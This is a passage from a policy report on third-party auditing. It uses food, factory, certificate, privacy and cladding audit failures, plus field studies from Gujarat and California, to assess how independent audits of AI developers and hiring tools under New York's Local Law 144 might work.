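But this works only as long as the auditor keeps checking. Once the developer tests, the audit prevents an average loss of 6, but the auditor saves only 3 of that and spends 5 on the check. The auditor then has a reason to skip it, and a developer who suspects this has a reason to stop testing. The penalty for a careless auditor would solve this problem too, because it makes checking worthwhile even when the auditor expects to find nothing.

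The developer also tends to put the extra care into what it expects the auditor to check. If the carts' auditor will test only for hacking, fear of a bad report gives the developer good reason to fix its passwords, but no new reason to test whether the carts stop for people on crutches. If its safety budget is fixed, the developer may even pay for the password fixes by cutting collision tests.

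## Five organisations that passed an audit before they failed

Laboratory experiments measure how well people check, but not who is held responsible after a disaster. Official inquiries, regulators and courts have examined five cases in which an outside body approved an organisation, its product or its controls, and serious harm then followed or came to light.

### Jensen Farms

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado infected 147 people in 28 states with the bacterium listeria, and 33 of them died, according to CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012). On 25 July, days before the first illness, an auditor had spent about four hours at the packing house and rated it "superior", with a score of 96 per cent.

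Large retailers required the audit, but the farm paid for it, as KUNC's *Little Accountability In Food Safety Audits* (2012) explains. The farm picked Primus Labs from a list of auditors that its distributor, Frontera, had approved, and Primus gave the job to a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety. Lin (2013) writes in *Challenges to Third-Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* that retailers demand such audits to avoid liability, protect their reputations and sell more food.

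The subcontractor had also audited the farm in 2010, when the farm still put chlorine in its wash water, and scored it 95 per cent. The owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, told congressional investigators that they then asked the auditor how to make the farm safer. They said he called their cooling machine, which reused its water, a possible source of contamination. The Jensens replaced it with equipment that had been used on potatoes, and stopped using chlorine. The auditor said he could not remember recommending the change. In September 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 39 samples from the packing house, and 13 contained listeria. FDA officials named the equipment and the untreated water as probable causes.

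The 2011 auditor noted the untreated water on the front page of his report but deducted no points and did not ask the farm to fix it. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) explains that the audit measured the farm against basic industry standards, not the FDA's guidance. The FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, and the subcontractor's president told the investigators, "Guidelines are opinions . . . regulations are law." Primus's president said his firm would be "a rogue element" if it pushed clients towards best practice.

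Bill Marler, a lawyer for many of the victims, argues in *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe* that Primus's own rules required auditors to put food safety first and to fail a farm for a single "egregious" fault. If he is right, the auditor was careless. Primus's account instead implies that the auditor correctly applied a standard that let a farm wash melons in untreated water and still score 96 per cent. No trial settled which account is correct.

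The farm went bankrupt, and the brothers pleaded guilty to six misdemeanours. A judge sentenced them to probation, including six months' home detention, and ordered each to pay $150,000 to the victims, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Statements Regarding The Sentencing Of Eric And Ryan Jensen*. A claims administrator valued 61 of the victims' claims at about $45.6 million, far more than the brothers were ordered to pay.

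Victims therefore also sued the auditor. By Marler's count, nine of the first twelve courts to rule let them proceed, several relying on section 324A. *FSMA and Auditor Liability* (Carvajal 2014) explains why two of the courts disagreed. One found that Primus had no duty to consumers, because it had given its report only to the farm and no evidence showed that the victims had relied on it. The other reasoned that the farm would not have shipped the melons if it had failed the audit. A Colorado judge took a similar view that October, writing that Primus "had control over when the cantaloupe would be released", as The Produce News' *Dismissal denied in Listeria-related Primus suits* reports. In February 2015 PrimusLabs (2015) announced that it had settled every case before trial. The terms are confidential, but Primus had only a $5 million insurance policy and had spent about half of it on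 motions by mid-2014.

### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

Most of the organisations behind the certificate had never inspected the factory. Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, wrote the standard, and a related body accredited the certifiers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* points out that neither carries out inspections. RINA issued the certificate, but a subcontractor did the audit.

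The factory's main customer was the German retailer KiK. In a statement published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says that an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings remained. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith.

RINA maintains that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A man who had worked there for five years partly supported this. He told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Removing the bars from the windows for a day would have been harder, so deception probably explains only part of what the auditors missed.

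In 2020 a Karachi court found that arsonists had started the fire. No one could expect an audit to prevent arson, but unlocked exits would have let more people escape.

*Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that the owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defence, claiming it proved they ran a model business. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay victims a further $5.15 million, though a German court later rejected a lawsuit against the company because it was filed too late. In 2018, survivors and campaigners brought a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

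### DigiNotar

A browser checks a secure website's digital certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued these certificates to businesses and the Dutch government. Browser makers can't inspect every issuer themselves, so they rely on audits. The accounting firm PwC audited DigiNotar and reported that its controls gave reasonable assurance that its keys and certificates were protected.

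In June 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar's network. The hacker created 531 false certificates, including one for Google, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. Anyone who had the Google certificate and could redirect internet traffic could pose as Gmail and read people's email. This may have affected up to 300,000 users in Iran.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the interim report of an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, describes weaknesses that an ordinary security test would probably have found. The servers that issued certificates were all on one Windows network, so a single stolen password could give access to all of them. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 June and cancelled some false certificates in July, but the public did not learn of the problem until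 late August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning.

The audit may have been careless, or it may have focused on procedures and hardly tested the network. Outsiders can't tell which without PwC's working papers. But the standards were probably too weak, since the industry later adopted detailed network security rules for certificate issuers, which took effect in 2013.

After DigiNotar's failure became public, browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, the Dutch state took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

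### Facebook

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook with an order requiring an outside assessment of the company's privacy practices every two years. Facebook hired PwC, which concluded in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), an American privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment.

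By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, much of it through an app that collected information about its users and their friends. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates this to between 2014 and 2016, which overlaps with the periods covered by the 2015 and 2017 assessments. Facebook had known since December 2015 that data from the app had reached Cambridge Analytica.

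PwC tested Facebook's controls against a privacy programme Facebook's own managers had described. If the programme did too little to stop apps from misusing data, the controls could work as described and still leave users exposed. It was also hard for outsiders to tell what the assessments covered. FTC staff wrote to PwC in June 2015 to ask about the scope of the latest one, especially at companies Facebook had acquired, and PwC (2015) explained it in a letter the following month.

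The FTC began its investigation only after newspapers reported the story in March 2018. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty, alleging that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy and had done too little about apps that it knew were breaking its rules (FTC, 2019). The penalty went to the government, but Facebook's parent company later paid $725 million to settle a class action by users.

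In its next assessment, a month before the penalty, PwC said it could not complete the work but would otherwise have found that the controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder or judged more strictly once the scandal had broken and the FTC was investigating than that the controls had got worse. A later assessor, working under the FTC's new order, also reported gaps and weaknesses.

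### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The owners had recently covered the building in combustible panels and insulation. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, had certified some of these products as complying with building regulations and guidance. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), certificates like these had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the refurbishment.

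The manufacturers deceived the certifiers. Arconic's panels could be riveted flat or folded into a box shape called a cassette, and the cassettes burned much more fiercely in tests. CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen* reports that Arconic concealed this difference from 2007 to 2017 and caused the BBA, which certified the panels, to make statements that Arconic knew were false.

The inquiry accepted that the BBA was a victim of dishonest manufacturers, but it blamed both certifiers for not scrutinising the information carefully enough. It also found that the BBA had "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers" instead of insisting on high standards, as quoted in Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*. A more sceptical certifier would have required test results for the cassettes before approving them.

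The certificates were only one of many failures. According to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*, the inquiry criticised almost every company involved in the refurbishment. It also faulted the government for not correcting its guidance on external walls. During the hearings, the inquiry's lead lawyer complained of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". In 2023, companies and public bodies agreed to pay about £150 million to some 900 survivors, residents and relatives of the dead. Police had warned that prosecutors would probably not decide on criminal charges before late 2026.

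### The cases compared

| Case | What the auditor examined | What it left out or disclaimed | Who relied on it, and why | What the auditee stopped or hid | Who answered or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Farms | Packing house, against basic industry standards | FDA guidance; tests for bacteria | Distributor and retailers, to limit liability and sell melons | Stopped chlorinating its wash water | Owners pleaded guilty; farm went bankrupt; auditor and retailers settled |
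| Ali Enterprises | Working conditions, against SA8000 | Changes after the visit, according to RINA | KiK, to place orders | Put up extinguishers only for audits, a worker said | KiK paid; RINA refused to sign an agreement |
| DigiNotar | Controls for issuing certificates | Probably detailed tests of network security | Browser makers and the Dutch government, to decide whom to trust | Hid the hack for about ten weeks | DigiNotar went bankrupt |
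| Facebook | Privacy controls, against Facebook's description of its programme | Whether that programme was good enough; treatment of acquired companies was unclear | FTC, to monitor its order | Did not tell the public what it knew about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook paid the government and users |
| Grenfell Tower | Manufacturers' evidence about cladding and insulation | Test results that manufacturers withheld | Designers, builders and building inspectors, to show compliance | Arconic hid how badly the cassettes burned | Companies and public bodies shared a settlement |

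### Why the audits failed

Better auditors would have helped in some of these cases but not all. The judgements in this table are interpretations of the evidence, and several are uncertain.

| Case | Deceived auditor | Narrow scope | Weak standard | Careless work | Payer's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Farms | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Likely |
| Ali Enterprises | Probably in part | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probable | Possible |
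| DigiNotar | No sign of it before the hack | Possible | Probable | Possible | Possible |
| Facebook | Possible | Probable | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Grenfell Tower | Yes | In part | Yes, including official guidance | Yes | Yes |

An auditor's best excuse for missing a problem is that the company deceived it, but this rarely excuses the auditor completely. Arconic's auditor could have caught the company's lie with one more request for test results, and the inspectors in Karachi could have looked at the windows. French judges reasoned similarly about the records of the breast implant maker PIP.

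The auditor at Jensen Farms saw the danger and wrote it down, and nobody had to deceive him. Either his employer had no criterion for lowering the score over it, or he failed to apply one. An AI auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own weak safety framework could likewise record a danger without lowering the developer's score.

The payer's influence is the hardest cause to prove because it works through the other causes. An auditor who wants to keep a client may accept a narrow contract or overlook a fault, and the result looks like narrow scope or carelessness. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) calls the conflict of interest a structural feature of any system in which the audited company pays the auditor. But companies pay for good audits too, so payment alone can't explain why these ones failed. The finding about the BBA is stronger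 evidence because the inquiry examined how BBA staff dealt with customers.

Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* reports that between 97.5 and 98.7 per cent of Primus's audits from 2008 to 2010 ended in a pass. Democrats on the congressional committee suspected that the conflict of interest might explain the high pass rates. Another possible explanation is that farms cleaned up before the auditor arrived, which would mean that auditing was working.

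Whatever the reason, a buyer learns very little from a pass that nearly everyone gets. Suppose 5 of every 100 packing houses are dangerous and 2 of the 100 fail the audit. Even if both of those are dangerous, so are 3 of the 98 that pass. At best, the audit has reduced the buyer's risk from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, which is much less than a buyer would infer from a score of 96.

### Where responsibility was diffused

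The clearest case of diffusion is Ali Enterprises. KiK says it ordered with confidence because auditors had found the factory safe. *Pakistan* (2020), an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the certificate left neither KiK nor the owners with an incentive to improve fire safety. This is more convincing about KiK than about the owners, who could see the locked exits and had reason to know the danger. After the fire, the owners cited the certificate, KiK cited its audits, and RINA cited changes at the factory.

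At Jensen Farms, the audit seems to have made buyers less careful but made it easier for victims to get compensation. Many large retailers began requiring listeria and salmonella tests on cantaloupes only after the outbreak. They could have done so earlier, though the audit may not be the only reason they didn't. When congressional investigators asked who was to blame, the farm, the distributor and the auditors all blamed someone else. But because the farm was bankrupt, it helped victims that they could also sue the auditor, another defendant with insurance, even though its policy was far too small.

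The Grenfell Tower fire involved both diffused responsibility and fraud. The certificates let designers, builders and inspectors assume that someone else had checked that the products were suitable, and so many organisations shared the blame that the inquiry took seven years to publish its full findings. But the manufacturers' dishonesty would have been dangerous even if everyone else had been clear about their own duties.

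Facebook's responsibility stayed clear because the FTC's order was addressed to Facebook, which also had the money to pay. PwC's favourable reports may have made the regulator less watchful, but they did not protect Facebook from the penalty. DigiNotar's case is closer to a simple audit failure. Browser makers relied on the audit, but there's no sign that DigiNotar neglected its network because an auditor was coming, and there was little doubt about who was to blame.

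A more recent case involves software companies, but the facts are still in dispute. An anonymous whistleblower has accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security reports and certificates. The whistleblower also accuses Delve of sending customers to auditors who gave their approval without proper checks. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

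### The disasters that audits prevent

Auditors can fairly object that a farm that passes an audit and then kills people gets more attention than one that fixes its water before anyone falls ill. After the outbreak, Primus said it could not count the lives it had saved. Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits* (2014) argues that audit standards "undoubtedly reduce" the risk of illness when companies follow them, even though the audits focus more on limiting buyers' liability than on protecting health. That opinion may well be right, but it only covers companies that follow the standards, and an audit is supposed to find out whether they do.

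Cases chosen because they ended badly can't show how often audits fail. If retailers require an audit of every supplier, the next outbreak will almost certainly start at an audited farm, even if audits prevent nine outbreaks out of ten. Adding similar cases, such as a peanut processor in 2009 and an egg producer in 2010, both highly rated by private auditors, doesn't reveal the failure rate either. That rate depends on the total number of audits, and Primus alone was doing about 15,000 a year.

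Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that 33 people died will give more weight to a sentence about untreated water than an auditor working through a long checklist would. This is a better defence for PwC at DigiNotar, where the weaknesses may have been hard to find in a complicated network, than for the auditor at Jensen Farms, who mentioned the water on the front page of his report.

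The objection is much weaker against the claim that these particular failures were avoidable. FDA officials thought the outbreak could probably have been prevented if the farm had followed existing guidance. And if the Jensens' account is true, the auditor's advice helped create the danger, and that harm would have to be weighed against any outbreaks that audits prevented.

The benefits of Primus's audits might be found among the farms that failed them. With 15,000 audits a year and a failure rate of 1.3 to 2.5 per cent, about 200 to 375 farm audits would have ended in failure each year. Some of those farms may have fixed a serious hazard as a result, while others may have hired a more lenient auditor. To find out, researchers would have to follow the farms afterwards and compare their safety records with those of similar unaudited farms.

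## Measured effects of audits and inspections in other fields

In studies of polluting factories in India and dangerous workplaces in California, better checks led to less harm. Studies of factory auditors and website certificates are less encouraging, but they measured what auditors reported and whom they approved, not whether anyone was safer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's waste water and smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The court that created the system included safeguards. For example, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for filing inaccurate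 reports.

The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year package of changes:

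- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

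The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but 59 per cent were over it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would pass without raising suspicion. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit when they were actually over it.

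Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not simply replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the typical spread of readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

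Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's records suggest this was because an honest report put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

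These plants responded to better auditing by taking more care, the opposite of the free riding in the economic model of the carts. The auditors in Gujarat gave information to a regulator that could punish the plant, but they did not share the cost of the damage or take over any of the cleaning.

### Which change did the work

The trial can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. The changes may also depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked, and checks would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

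In the Gujarat trial, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The trial does not show that pooled payment works on its own.

The trial also had no group of plants exempt from the audit requirement, so it showed that good audits worked better than corrupt ones, but not whether corrupt audits were better than none. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and they warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with auditors. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

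### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces are more dangerous than average, which makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look helpful. Adjusting statistically for these differences can still give highly inaccurate results, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which describes a trial of workplace inspections.

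California's workplace safety agency unintentionally avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that had been eligible but were not chosen. They paired workplaces in the same industry and region, and of similar size where possible.

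Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the benefit lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales. About 4 per cent of inspected companies had closed by 2006, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

The researchers used insurance claims to count injuries because the companies' own injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often find that a company has left injuries out of its log and tell it to keep better records, so logged injuries can rise even as the workplace gets safer. After regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars each for poor record-keeping in the 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

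The study is strong evidence that an outside check can reduce harm, but the inspectors worked for the government, and the companies neither chose nor paid them. It covered only single-site companies with at least ten employees, in one state. It may also understate the benefit, because the possibility of an inspection may have made the uninspected companies more careful too.

### What makes factory auditors thorough

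Commercial auditors work under contract. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what affects how many problems they report. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large company that checked suppliers against their customers' codes of conduct. The codes covered matters such as child labour, working hours and blocked fire exits, and the average audit found 6.5 violations.

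Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the customer did. They also reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, even allowing for how many audits the factory had been through. A returning auditor may look in the same places as last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Mixed teams of men and women found 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams.

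The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so differences between good and bad factories don't fully explain these results. But the company did not assign auditors at random, and nobody repeated the audits to check which teams were right. A team may have listed more violations because it noticed more or because it objected to smaller problems. The study also didn't measure injuries or unpaid wages, so it doesn't show whether workers were better off with the stricter teams.

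Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other fields that makes it more likely that the stricter teams were also more accurate. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Who pays and chooses the inspector also matters in other industries. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid testers that have failed their cars, which rewards lenient testers.

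### The privacy seals that attracted worse websites

Even if an auditor treats every client alike, its certificate can mislead people if untrustworthy companies are more likely to apply for it. In the early 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, and its customers included Microsoft and eBay. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites that had TRUSTe's seal with about half a million other popular sites. He judged each site's trustworthiness using automatic tests by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor signed up with disposable email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on isolated computers to look for spyware.

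Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one. About 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy ones, so having it was evidence against a site's trustworthiness. Economists call this *adverse selection*. The seal was fairly easy to get because TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it, and a dubious site has more to gain from looking respectable.

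The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members seems to have grown over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4 per cent of its members were by January 2006. TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything. Its terms also forbade the public to rely on the seal.

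TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site that earned it had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because a site can improve to earn a seal and still be worse than average. Edelman measured which sites had seals, not whether getting a seal changed them. He also relied on SiteAdvisor's ratings, which marked sites down for sending too much email, while TRUSTe did not. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been wrong on average.

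BBBOnLine ran a stricter privacy seal scheme, which did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy, though with so few sites this could be luck. BBBOnLine required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and evaluated applicants in detail. It also had a backlog of applications, attracted far fewer sites and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

### When auditing reduced harm

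| Study | What it compared | Effect on reports or certificates | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Reformed audits with ordinary ones | About 80 per cent fewer false passes | Less pollution, mainly from the dirtiest plants |
| California | A random government inspection with none | Not studied | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries |
| Factory auditors | Different audit teams and payers | Fewer violations reported by returning, less trained or supplier-paid auditors | Not measured |
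| TRUSTe | Websites with and without a seal | Untrustworthy sites more likely to have a seal | Not measured |

None of these studies compared an ordinary commercial audit, which the audited company arranges and pays for, with no audit at all. That comparison would be the most useful one for AI, where most audits are of this kind. In both studies that found less harm, the company could not choose its checker, the checker's pay did not depend on pleasing the company, and an authority could act on a bad result. Gujarat's reform also had someone checking the auditors. Two studies can't establish that all of these conditions are necessary, but Gujarat's results suggest that honest audits may not be enough unless an authority acts on them. At plants slightly over the pollution limit, auditors also became more honest, but pollution hardly changed.

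Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from organic food to nursing homes and found that every one gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever the auditee chose and paid the auditor, the system also required accreditation. They cite a study in which financial auditors did better work if the American audit oversight board was allowed to inspect them, which it typically wasn't for auditors of foreign companies. That fits the results from Gujarat. The evidence on publishing results is more mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspection results were public, but others found similar schemes ineffective. Raji and colleagues add that these features may work only in combination, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

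Patients at 205 English hospitals rated the wards cleaner during periods when inspectors were visiting. An audit that the auditee expects may reduce harm only while it lasts.

### Which of these conditions AI auditing shares

AI auditors are easier to check than pollution auditors in one respect. A second auditor can repeat the first one's tests on an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's waste water changes from day to day, so a second reading never tests quite the same thing. This requires the developer to keep the copy and give the second auditor the same access. Many AI audits also cover staff and procedures, which can't be copied.

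The other conditions are mostly missing. Developers generally choose their auditors, and Illinois will let them continue. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but the Illinois auditor will mainly check a developer against the developer's own safety framework. The power to cut off a factory's electricity is a much bigger threat than the fines in the Illinois Act.

AI systems change quickly, so the benefits of an audit may not last as the benefits of inspections did in California. If an inspector makes a workshop put a guard on a saw, the guard may still be there five years later. But a developer may replace an audited model within months, and the new model may not include the fix.

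There are also few developers of the most advanced models, so it is affordable to examine each one closely, but losing a single client could cost an auditor much of its income. Rotating auditors may not solve this problem, because a new one could need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about a client. Returning factory auditors reported 4 per cent fewer violations, but that may be an acceptable loss in exchange for such knowledge.

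Developers that volunteer for audits today may be unusually careful, as TRUSTe's first members seem to have been. If an audit becomes a selling point and some auditors are easy to satisfy, less careful developers will have a reason to buy one too. Even if audits were compulsory, developers could still choose a lenient auditor.

There are too few AI developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them, and the worst harms are too rare to measure the effect of audits by counting them. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits would halve that chance. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 37 per cent without audits and 61 per cent with them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits had worked.

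The effects of audits would be much easier to measure for hiring tools and hospital carts, because thousands of employers and hospitals use such systems and the harms are common enough to count. A regulator could choose at random which of them to inspect, as California did, and then compare the harms at inspected and uninspected organizations. It would need figures that the inspection doesn't distort. For the carts, that would mean counting injury claims from patients and visitors, because the hospital's own incident log might get longer just because an inspector had told the staff to fill it in.

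## What audits of AI systems have found and changed so far

No regulator appears to have run such a trial on AI systems yet, but auditors have examined hiring tools in New York City, large online platforms in the European Union and one of the companies building the most advanced models. None of this work had a comparison group, so it can show what the auditors found and what happened next, but rarely whether the findings caused what followed.

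### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. If the hospital group were in New York City and followed the law, the nurse would at least know that software was going to score her.

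The city's rules cover these tools only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. A hospital whose recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview could decide that the law does not apply to it.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool only gives scores, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The combinations can expose a problem that the simpler ratios hide, as in this invented example:

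| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 38 | 76% |

The tool selects 44 per cent of all women and 50 per cent of all men, a ratio of 88 per cent. The ratio for Black applicants is also 88 per cent. Only the ratio for Black women is below the usual 80 per cent threshold.

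Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer can publish the 76 per cent and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require tests for age or disability, so the audit that missed the nurse's problem would have satisfied it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out certain periods of historical data if they disclose it.

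### The employer's duty and the vendor's data

The law places all these duties on the employer and none on the vendor that sells the tool. The vendor often holds the scores and controls the software that an auditor needs to examine, so many employers depend on the vendor's cooperation to comply.

A vendor can commission one audit and share it with all its customers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This saves money, but a ratio calculated from pooled data can be nearly meaningless for a particular employer. Suppose a tool selected 30 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants at a hospital, while the vendor's other customers had 10,000 applicants of each sex and the tool selected 30 per cent of both. Women's selection rate would be 50 per cent of men's at the hospital, but 99.5 per cent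 in the pooled data.

Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who are auditors themselves, list data reliability and the inclusion of different demographic groups among the difficulties they met in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Their company sells software for these audits, so it stands to gain from demand for better ones, but their complaint matches what the interviewees said.

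### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for evidence that employers were following the law. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell which.

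Nearly all the ratios in the audits researchers found were above 80 per cent. Most of these tools may be fair by this measure, but the high ratios may have more to do with which employers were willing to publish than with hiring tools in general. An employer that publishes a ratio of 60 per cent gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so fines can build up, but only if the city notices.

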